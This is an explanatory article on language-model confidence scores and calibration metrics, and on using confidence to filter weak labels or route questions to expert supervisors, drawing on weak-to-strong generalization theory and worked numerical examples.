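# Measuring a language model's confidence in its answers and using it to decide where supervision is needed

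## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to do labelling that people used to do by hand, such as deciding whether a comment is abusive, a proof is sound, or a contract contains a certain clause. Usually there are too many questions for anyone to read, a model can label all of them cheaply but imperfectly, and a better supervisor, either a human expert or a stronger model, can label only a few. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at the asset manager BlackRock, where labelled examples are scarce because deciding whether a chatbot conversation amounts to investment advice often takes legal expertise. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies a version of the problem in which a model proposes a label for every item, a person can check some of them, and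 the person's label replaces the model's on each item checked.

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely a model's answer to a particular question is to be correct. People usually use these scores to decide which answers to check.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a score is to ask for it. Stated confidence is a probability or a verbal rating that the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is; the literature calls this verbalized confidence. Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, tokens being the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In the notation of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the probability of an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a question *x* is

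$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The product tends to shrink as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its *T*-th root to compare long answers with short ones.

Sample agreement needs no access to probabilities. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and uses the share of answers that agree as the confidence score (known as self-consistency in the literature). A probe is a small classifier that requires access to the model's internals. Researchers train it to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while producing the answer.

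All of these depend on how they are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token confidence. Token confidence averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by token confidence also changed, enough to determine whether token confidence looked better or worse than stated confidence. A cut-off chosen under one prompt therefore may not work under another.

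### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if its values match the accuracy of the answers that carry them: of the answers that get 70% confidence, 70% are correct. Nobody can check this on a single answer, which is simply right or wrong. The common test takes *N* answers whose correctness is known and sorts them into *M* bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). It then averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, in proportion to their size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

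$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The analyst chooses the bins, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that this choice can change which of two methods scores better.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. Its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and put your money on the one with the higher confidence; AUROC is how often you win. Writing *s* for the score, *x*⁺ for the correct answer and *x*⁻ for the wrong one,

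$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr\bigl(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\bigr)+\tfrac12\Pr\bigl(s(x^+)=s(x^-)\bigr)$$

The second term gives ties half credit (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026), so a score with no information gets 0.5. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change AUROC as long as the order stays the same. For this reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for stated confidence, which models often report on a skewed scale, and for sample agreement, which can only move in steps of a tenth when there are ten samples.

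Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the answers that remain after the least confident ones are dropped, and coverage is the share of answers that remain. Selective accuracy is closer to what a user of the score gets. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) measures accuracy across the whole range of coverage and reports the area under that curve. Quoting a selective accuracy without its coverage is misleading because a model that declines every hard question will make few errors on the rest, as Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wrong with Confidence*.

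The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. In a decomposition that Lin and colleagues recount, one term of the score grows with miscalibration, another lowers the score when confidence separates easy cases from hard ones, and a third depends only on the model's accuracy. The third term complicates comparisons between models. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie with a Brier score of 0.103, but Claude was right 76.0% of the time and Gemini 82.7%. If each model had reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, the scores would have been about 0.182 for Claude and 0.143 for Gemini. Claude's confidence reports therefore improved on that baseline by roughly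 twice as much as Gemini's, despite the tie.

The measures can give very different results. For example, suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. It could report a confidence of 0.70 for every answer, or it could report 0.99 for each correct answer and 0.95 for each wrong one.

| | Always 0.70 | 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.278 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.271 |
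| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the most confident 70% | 70% | 100% |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to select answers, since they all tie. The other score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving 0.99 to the right ones and 0.95 to the wrong ones. Its ECE is large because both values fall into the same bin, where mean confidence is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.978 and accuracy is 0.70. The constant score even has a better Brier score, because that measure heavily penalises a confidence of 0.95 in a wrong answer.

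A score that is 0.99 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones is much easier to repair than a constant score. Anyone with a few dozen checked answers would notice the pattern and could relabel the two values as 1 and 0. Relabelling can't repair a constant score, because right and wrong answers would still share the same value.

Choosing which answers to keep or check requires only discrimination, because only the ranking of the scores matters. Setting a threshold with a known error rate also requires calibration. For example, a user of the second scheme who accepts every answer scored above 0.9, expecting at most one error in ten, will accept all the answers and get three errors in ten.

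Nearly constant scores also occur in practice. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) gave models 398 problems in theoretical computer science and compared their confidence with the decisions of an external verifier. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest calibration error, between 1.7% and 2.5% depending on the setting. However, the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so a model that gave every proof a confidence of roughly 2% would have a similarly low error. The benchmark's commentary includes the same caution. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does not highlight ECE in some of its comparisons because recalibration methods that push all scores toward the same value reach an ECE near zero. Scores can also cluster near the maximum. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested Apple's on-device language model and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99%, with an AUROC of 0.529 on factual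 questions and 0.519 on mathematics. Its confidence was therefore badly calibrated and barely better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

### Teachers, students and weak labels

Labels are often used to train another model. The model that supplies the labels is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced weak-to-strong training, in which the teacher is the less capable of the two. Its labels are called weak labels, and many of them are wrong. Researchers use this setup as a stand-in for people supervising models that surpass them, which they cannot yet study directly.

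The usual yardstick is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It compares the student with the weak teacher and with a ceiling, which is a copy of the student that trained on true labels. The research group EleutherAI writes it as

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling 80% and the student 75%, PGR is 0.75. A student that copies its teacher exactly, including its mistakes, gets 0, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. PGR is more sensitive to small changes in the student's score when the teacher and the ceiling are close together, because it divides by the gap between them. A one-point change moves PGR by 0.05 in this example, but would move it by 0.5 if the gap were two points.

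A PGR value is also specific to a dataset and pair of models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand on a set of chat preferences. These methods included training on confident weak labels, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same task. When the researchers applied one of the agents' better methods to a production-scale model, the model's score on the held-out evaluation rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

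### Two uses of the same score

A confidence score can help with labelling in two ways. The first is to train a student on the teacher's most confident answers, in the hope that they are mostly right. The relevant measure is purity, the share of the student's training labels that are correct, which is the same as the teacher's selective accuracy. The second is to send the questions with the least confident answers to the better supervisor, in the hope that the supervisor's time goes to questions the model gets wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this second use active learning when the purpose is to collect labels for training.

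The two combine naturally, and researchers combined them long before the current language models. *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Deep Image Classification* (2017) sent the minority of images with uncertain predictions to human annotators and used the model's own predictions as labels for the confident majority. The method began with a high confidence threshold because an image classifier is unreliable early in its training.

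AUROC averages over the whole ranking, so it doesn't show whether a score is more reliable at the top or the bottom. For example, two scores could both have an AUROC of 0.9 on the same 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Score A ranks 30 wrong answers first, then all 700 right ones, then the other 270 wrong ones. Score B ranks 630 right answers first, then all 300 wrong ones, then the other 70 right ones.

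A student trained on B's top 100 answers gets only correct labels. If it trains on A's top 100 instead, 30 of the labels are wrong, the same error rate as with no selection. But A is better for a supervisor who can check 100 answers, because A's bottom 100 are all errors, while B's include only 30. Someone who chooses a score by AUROC alone could therefore pick the wrong one for either purpose.

### Confident errors

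The 30 wrong answers at the top of score A are confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model assigns high confidence. Neither use of the score catches them. Training on the most confident answers adds them to the student's training set as if they were true. Checking the least confident answers misses them unless the budget covers almost the whole pool. In a combined scheme like the one for images, they become training labels unchecked.

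*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls mistakes made with high confidence "unknown unknowns" and gives a simple example of how they arise. A classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats may learn to go by colour alone. It will then label every white dog as a cat, with high confidence. Active learning cannot find such mistakes, because it searches where confidence is low. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) compares the problem to a teacher who rechecks only the answers where a pupil hesitated.

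Even a well-calibrated score assigns high confidence to some wrong answers. If it assigns 0.95 to 50,000 answers, about 2,500 of them are wrong, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the correct ones.

How common they are depends on where one draws the line. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, collected questions that a model answered correctly again and again, then changed the prompt slightly until it failed on some of them. They set the certainty threshold at the value that best separated right answers from wrong, and between 10% and 40% of the errors still lay above it. Those models were small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the errors were of a special kind. Newer models show something similar in ordinary answers. Sadi and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open models in 2026, each question once in full and once with a key detail missing,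 and 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedging separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.56. (These were hedges that the models produced unprompted, which is a cruder signal than a probability on request.)

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps expose only some errors. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* distinguishes arbitrary errors, where the answer changes between attempts, from cases in which a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. In its example of an arbitrary error, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. Repetition does not expose consistent errors, which seem to make up much of the remaining error in strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT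 Score* (2026) reports that when frontier models missed a question on the American law-school admission test, they typically chose the same wrong option in all five attempts. A majority vote over five answers corrected GPT-5 on only 18 of 1,037 questions.

Longer reasoning may add to the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without otherwise changing the models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be the same with reasoning on.

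A second model from another company is at best a partial check on a model's answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that, on 46 difficult science questions, two of three Claude models each picked the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 more often than chance would explain, and that both models in each pair were highly confident in these shared errors. The third Claude model showed the same tendency, but there were only 12 questions that both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong, too few to draw a conclusion.

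The direct way to find confident errors is to have the supervisor check some confident answers. Lakkaraju and colleagues took only items above a confidence threshold and grouped them by similar features and confidence. They asked the supervisor about a few items from each group, then returned more often to the groups where errors had turned up, while still trying the others occasionally. This method relies on confident errors clustering, as the errors on white dogs do, and on the data containing a feature that distinguishes the cluster. Without such a feature, no method of this kind can do better than checking confident answers at random.

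## What theory says about choosing examples by confidence

### The arithmetic of a label budget

Suppose a teacher has answered 1,000 questions and its confidence scores divide the answers into three groups. The accuracy of each group determines how many errors an expert will find there.

| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Errors found per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 95% | 30 | 5 |
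| Medium | 300 | 70% | 90 | 30 |
| Low | 100 | 40% | 60 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 180 | 18 |

An expert with time to label 100 answers will correct about 18 errors if they pick answers at random and 60 if they label the low-confidence group. Labeling the low-confidence group reduces the error rate of the whole set from 18% to 12%. Another 300 labels would correct the errors in the medium-confidence group as well. The 30 high-confidence errors would remain, and the expert would have to check about 20 answers to find each one.

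Checking only low-confidence answers makes sense if the goal is to have as few wrong labels as possible, since each check there removes twelve times as many errors on average as a check in the high-confidence group. But this assumes that the high-confidence answers are 95% accurate. If they were 85% accurate, they would contain 90 errors, and an expert who checked only low-confidence answers could not notice. Moving 20 of the 100 labels to the high-confidence group would mean correcting about 11 fewer errors. The expert would find one error on average in those 20 answers if the group is 95% accurate and three if it is 85% accurate, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart.

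A student trained only on the high-confidence group gets 5% wrong labels instead of 18%. It also misses 250 correct answers from the other groups, which tend to come from harder questions. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) measured this on competition mathematics problems, using a probe on the teacher's activations as the confidence score. With a small teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, their filter kept 239 of the 335 problems in the easiest band and 14 of the 890 in the hardest. Most of the 14 hard problems it kept had wrong labels. An answer-matching program accepted 76% of the kept answers in the easiest band and 21% in the hardest.

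If we buy labels for the low-confidence group and combine it with the high-confidence group, the training set has 700 examples, of which 4.3% are wrong, and still includes the hardest questions.

### Bounding the share of wrong labels

Each group's accuracy is unknown in advance and has to be estimated from a sample of checked answers. By chance, the sample can make a group look more accurate than it is. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the probability that the estimate is off by more than a given amount.

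Fix a confidence threshold, and let *r* be the unknown share of wrong labels among the answers above it. Check *n* of those answers, drawn at random, and let *r̂* be the share that turn out wrong. For any margin *ε*, the inequality gives

$$\Pr\bigl(r\ge \hat r+\varepsilon\bigr)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to *δ*, the risk of error that the user accepts, and solving for *ε* gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

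$$r\le \hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The user then picks the lowest threshold at which this bound stays within the target.

For example, suppose that 2% of the checked answers are wrong, the target is at most 10% wrong labels, and *δ* is 0.05. With 200 checked answers, the margin is 8.7 points and the bound is 10.7%, which is above the target. About 235 checks are enough to meet the target, and with 300 the margin falls to 7.1 points and the bound to 9.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, so strict targets require many checks. A 1% target would need about 15,000, even if every checked label were correct.

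These numbers are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that the frequency of a rare event varies little from sample to sample. An exact binomial calculation for 4 errors in 200 checks gives an upper limit of about 4.5% at the same *δ*, so those 200 checks would have been enough. The simple formula is convenient for planning, but anyone paying for expert labels should use the binomial limit.

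Only checked answers above the threshold count towards *n*. Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied the rule to chess puzzles, where a label is the teacher's proposed move. They had 3,000 checked puzzles, a 10% target and a *δ* of 0.1. The lowest threshold that passed was 0.895. It kept 16.1% of the pool, and fewer than 10% of the kept labels were wrong. Only about 474 of the checked puzzles were above that threshold, so most of them served only to locate it.

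The formula applies only to a single threshold fixed in advance. A user who tries thousands and keeps the loosest one that passes will sometimes pick one that passed by luck. The standard correction divides *δ* by the number of thresholds tried. With 3,000 candidates, the margin on 474 answers grows from 4.9 to 10.4 points, which exceeds the target even with no observed errors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that no threshold passed after the correction; the best bound was about 15.1%. Their reported result therefore has only the weaker, uncorrected guarantee.

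One remedy is to try only 100 thresholds, which would reduce the margin on 474 answers to 8.5 points. Another is to choose the threshold on half the checked puzzles and compute the bound on the other half. This needs no correction and would leave about 237 answers, with a margin of 7.0 points. Splitting the data looks like the better option here.

The guarantee also fails if the checked answers are not a random sample of the pool. This matters particularly for probes, which can rank answers poorly on a new kind of task. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a probe on general-knowledge exam questions and applied it to five other multiple-choice sets, its AUROC was 0.92. A probe trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions reached only 0.56. A threshold set on the chess answers would therefore carry no guarantee for the multiple-choice ones. Checking a random sample of the new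 pool restores the guarantee, but with such a poor ranking there may be no threshold that meets the target. PAC ("probably approximately correct") labelling uses guarantees of this kind to divide the whole labelling job between a model and an expert.

Even where the bound holds, it limits only the overall share of wrong labels. In a set with 5% wrong labels, the errors might be scattered at random or concentrated in one topic where every label is wrong, and these two cases can produce very different student models.

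### How a student corrects its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out conditions under which a student won't learn its teacher's mistakes. In their running example, the teacher is a crude rule for sorting film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal.

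A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing more. This is harder for a student built on a pretrained sentence model, because reviews with similar meanings have similar representations whichever of the two words they contain. Suppose a glowing review mentions a "horrible" villain and so gets a negative label. If the student fits that label, it will tend to label similar glowing reviews negative too, although the teacher correctly labeled most of them positive. The student therefore fits the training labels better overall if it predicts positive for this review, despite the teacher's label.

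To make this precise, call two reviews neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. The student is robust at a review if it gives the review and all its neighbours the same label. Within one class, such as the positive reviews, let *α* be the share of labelled reviews that the teacher gets wrong. The expansion constant *c* describes how thoroughly the right and wrong labels mix: any large enough set of correctly labelled reviews, making up a share *u* of them, must have neighbours among more than *cu* of the mislabelled ones. If *ρ* is the share of reviews where the student is not robust and *D* the share where it disagrees with the teacher, then for a student that fits the labels reasonably well

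$$\text{student error}\le \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho+D+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right)$$

If a teacher is wrong on 20% of a class, a student that got everything right would disagree with it on exactly those 20%. With *D* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and a fully robust student, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16. So any fully robust student that disagrees with the teacher on at most 20% of the class is wrong on at most 16%, less than the teacher's 20%. Without the expansion condition, the same disagreement would guarantee only an error below 40%.

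Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews from IMDb. On negative reviews they measured a *c* of 0.85, and the teacher was wrong on 11% while the student was wrong on 4%. On positive reviews *c* was only 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than the teacher, with an error rate of 35% compared with 33%. The bound was 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, so it correctly separated the class where the student improved from the one where it didn't. However, this is one dataset, and measuring *c* required a heuristic search for the worst case as well as the true labels, so the theory can more readily explain a result afterwards than predict one without labels.

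A second theorem covers reviews that the teacher left unlabelled. It requires them to have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled reviews, in suitable proportions. With *ρ′* for the share of unlabelled reviews where the student is not robust, and *q* for the size below which a set need not expand, the bound is

$$\text{error on unlabelled}\le\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)\rho'+\max\left(q,\ \frac{D-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right)$$

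The student's error on IMDb reviews that the rule left unlabelled was at most 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones over five runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The unlabelled case is the one that matters for filtering, because a confidence filter removes the teacher's doubtful answers. If the 400 less confident answers in the label-budget example are dropped, the student may still learn to answer those questions, provided that they resemble questions it did train on. With 5% wrong labels, *c* = 0.8, a fully robust student and a negligible *q*, the formula gives an error rate of at most 1.4% on the dropped questions, where the teacher was wrong on 37.5%. That is too low to expect in practice and shows how strong the assumption of resemblance is, since hard mathematics problems are not paraphrases of easy ones.

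Both theorems also require the teacher to be right on more than half of each class. Language models often fail this condition on hard material. Qwen3-1.7B solves fewer than 5% of the problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The low-confidence group in the label-budget example, at 40% accuracy, would also fail it if the group formed its own class. There would then be no theoretical basis for expecting the student to correct the group's labels by itself, which is a reason to buy labels for that group or leave it out.

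Robustness is a less serious problem. The prompt changes that Simhi and colleagues used show that we can't expect perfect robustness, but Lang and colleagues also prove versions of both theorems that only require students to give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours.

This theory predicts that a student will have trouble correcting confident errors. The white dogs labelled as cats, for example, have other white dogs as their nearest neighbours, all with the same wrong label. The student has no correctly labelled dogs nearby unless its own representation places white dogs close to black ones. A search like that of Lakkaraju and colleagues can find such errors because they cluster, but the clustering also makes a student more likely to copy them. A student can correct scattered errors more easily, though an expert will find them harder to locate.

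*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) assumes instead that the teacher's outputs come from the right concept and that its weaker ability only corrupts them. This assumption fits a teacher that has learned the concept of a dog but sometimes mislabels one, though it poorly describes a teacher that has learned to classify by colour.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

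A different line of theory relates the student's improvement to how far it departs from its teacher's labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider students that predict a number and measure error as the mean squared difference. They call the student's error on the teacher's labels the misfit, and prove that

$$\text{student error}\le\text{teacher error}-\text{misfit}$$

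If the teacher's error is 5 and the trained student still differs from the teacher's labels by 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof is geometric. Each possible prediction function is a point in space, and the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between their predictions. Training picks the point nearest to the teacher from the set of functions that the student can learn. The theorem assumes that this set contains the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus that from student to truth, which is the inequality above. The student therefore does not inherit the part of the teacher's error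 that it cannot represent.

In experiments by Charikar and colleagues on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit. They also used teacher error minus misfit to choose among eight teachers. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the teacher with the lowest value (0.897) produced the best student, but that student's error was 1.071, so the simple inequality did not hold exactly. A second version of the theorem adds error terms for limited data and for students that can't quite represent the truth.

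Disagreement between the student and its teacher is a good sign only if the student has the better representation. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the disagreement measured how much accuracy the student lost. A large disagreement alone therefore doesn't show which model is right.

This means that filtering out a wrong label helps only if the student would have learned the error. Errors that the student can't represent do little harm in training, and a teacher's confidence score doesn't indicate which errors those are. The theorem also applies only to the mix of questions that the student trained on, so after filtering by confidence, it guarantees a gain only on questions where the teacher is confident.

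Changing the mix of examples can itself do harm. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) found that the student gains noticeably less when a minority group's share of the labelled data is very different from its share of the unlabelled data that the teacher then labels. Its remedy also filters examples by confidence, but it uses the student's confidence and adds a training loss that reacts less strongly to confident wrong labels.

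The convexity assumption holds if training adjusts only a model's last linear layer, but not if it adjusts the whole network, as is common with language models. Two later papers loosen the assumption. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification and replace the convex set with weighted averages of *k* strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as *k* grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops convexity, which adds a term that would not weaken the result if convexity held.

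Neither change helps when the student is large enough to memorise its teacher's labels, because its misfit can then fall to almost nothing, and the guaranteed gain falls with it. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching limit for classification. The student's error can differ from the teacher's, in either direction, by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces that disagreement, so it also limits how much the student can improve on the teacher.

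They saw this happen with models that judged which of two chatbot replies was less harmful. GPT-2-XL was trained on labels from the much smaller GPT-2-Base, which scored 90.95%. After enough passes over those labels, GPT-2-XL became less accurate than its teacher. These models are small and old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that. The filter matters much more for a student that trains until it fits every label than for one that trains briefly, which may be unaffected by many of the wrong labels.

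### How calibration passes from teacher to student

Students trained on weak labels have confidence scores too, and people may want to use those scores to choose the next round of training data. Yao and colleagues bound how far a student's calibration can move from its teacher's. They measure disagreement by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence *d*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, taken here between the two models' predictions. For questions with two possible answers, their theorem amounts to

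$$\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{student}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{teacher}}\bigr|\le\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

The proof does not require convexity. The bound is loose, because a divergence of 0.01 allows the two calibration errors to differ by 0.10, about twice the calibration error of the smallest teachers in the experiments (0.049 for Pythia-70M and 0.042 for GPT-2-Base). The bound is informative only when the student is nearly a copy of the teacher.

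The experiments agree with it in that range. The larger students started out worse calibrated than their small teachers. As Yao and colleagues trained them longer on the weak labels, calibration error and accuracy both fell towards the teacher's. When they trained a given student with increasingly capable teachers, its calibration error first fell and then rose.

So imitating a well-calibrated teacher can make a student less accurate while making it look better calibrated. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly gives high confidence to the same wrong answers, so filtering by its confidence would let through the same errors. The theorem also gives no useful bound on how far the student's discrimination can fall.

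### Equally accurate teachers can differ in value

If a student learns only the teacher errors that it can represent, a teacher's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness. Li and Cai (2026) give a small example in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. A student can represent one direction of variation in the data but not another. Part of the truth lies in the second direction, so the student has an error of 2 even with perfect labels. Two teachers each have an average squared error of 5, made up of one part of 4 and another of 1.

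| | Part the student learns | Part it leaves behind | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large error in the direction the student can't represent | 1 | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Large error in the direction it can represent | 4 | 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

One student beats its teacher and the other does worse, though the teachers are equally accurate.

Adding unlabelled questions doesn't help tell such teachers apart. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the questions, the labels from two teachers and the students trained on them are identical, but the truth differs. The best mixture gives the first teacher a weight of 5/8 in one situation and 3/8 in the other. Agreement between teachers can't identify the right weights either, because it doesn't reveal an error that they all share.

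In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 true labels were enough to decide whether training on each of up to 256 label mixtures would help, as long as all the mixtures involved the same underlying question. When the 256 mixtures involved independent questions, the number of labels needed rose to 749.

The proofs assume squared error and a student whose predictions are linear in its training labels, such as a final layer trained on a fixed representation. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model violates the linearity assumption. All the experiments use synthetic data. In one ensemble with structured errors, teacher accuracy and value to the student had a rank correlation of only 0.34, but that ensemble was built to show the effect, and the paper doesn't establish how often it occurs in practice.

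The results concern several teachers labelling the same questions, whereas a confidence filter also changes which questions are included. The same caution still seems to apply. Two filters can each leave 5% wrong labels, one with scattered slips and the other with a consistent mistake that the student can easily learn, and they would have equal purity. A better way to choose between them would be to train a student on each filtered set and compare the students on a few hundred randomly chosen questions with true labels, including questions that both filters discarded.

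## Tests of confidence read from a model's answers

The theory starts from a given confidence score, but anyone who wants to filter or route labels has to choose one. The scores that are easiest to obtain use only the text a model writes and the probabilities it assigns to that text. Researchers have compared these scores since 2022 and have often disagreed about which is best.

### Five signals and what they cost

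To get a model's stated confidence, the user asks for it along with the question. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) contains a prompt that later studies often reuse. With this prompt, the user asks the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is right. The model writes its guess on one line and a number such as 0.85 on the next, and a short program extracts the number. Some users ask for a percentage instead, or ask for the confidence in a second message after the model has answered.

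Token confidence requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The length-normalised version takes the *T*-th root of the product of an answer's *T* token probabilities, which is their geometric mean. Filler can raise this score and hide a doubtful word. For example, an answer with three tokens of probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a score of 0.71. If the model puts the same answer in a sentence with seven more tokens that are all nearly certain, the product is still about 0.36 but the score rises to 0.90.

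P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. To measure it, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its "proposed answer" and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. The judgement is a single token, so there is no need to combine probabilities across an answer of varying length.

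Sample agreement and semantic entropy both need repeated answers. Suppose a user asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia:

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice | 0.6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" three times | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" once | 0.1 |

Sample agreement is 0.6 if the user counts both phrasings of Canberra as the same answer, and 0.4 if a program only matches identical text. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning first. It then computes the Shannon entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, with *q* for each group's share:

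$$H=-\sum_{c}q_c\log_2 q_c=0.442+0.521+0.332\approx1.30\text{ bits}$$

The entropy would be 1.85 bits without the grouping. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives its range as zero if all the samples agree to log₂ *N* if all *N* of them differ, which is 3.32 bits for ten samples. Low entropy means high confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes versions that weight each group by the probability with which the model generated the answers in it, instead of by the number of answers.

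Entropy also depends on how the answers outside the largest group are spread. If the four answers other than Canberra had named four different cities, agreement would still be 0.6, but entropy would rise to 1.77 bits. But if the model made the same mistake every time and answered "Sydney" in all ten samples, agreement would be 1 and entropy would be 0, the most confident values possible.

The signals differ widely in cost:

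| Signal | Model calls per question | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, given with the answer | 1 | No |
| Token confidence | 1 | Yes |
| P(True) | 2 | Yes |
| P(True) after showing the model five of its own samples | 6 | Yes |
| Sample agreement, ten samples | 10 | No |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 10, plus up to 90 comparisons | Only if weighted by probability |

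Ten answers form 45 pairs, and a common test of whether two answers mean the same thing is to check that each implies the other, which gives the 90 comparisons. A small classifier can make these with little compute. Generating the ten answers takes most of the compute, especially with reasoning models, which work through the whole problem again for each sample. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample.

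### The first comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, most of which had only been pretrained. They began with multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter. The largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, because the models rarely chose that option even when it was right.

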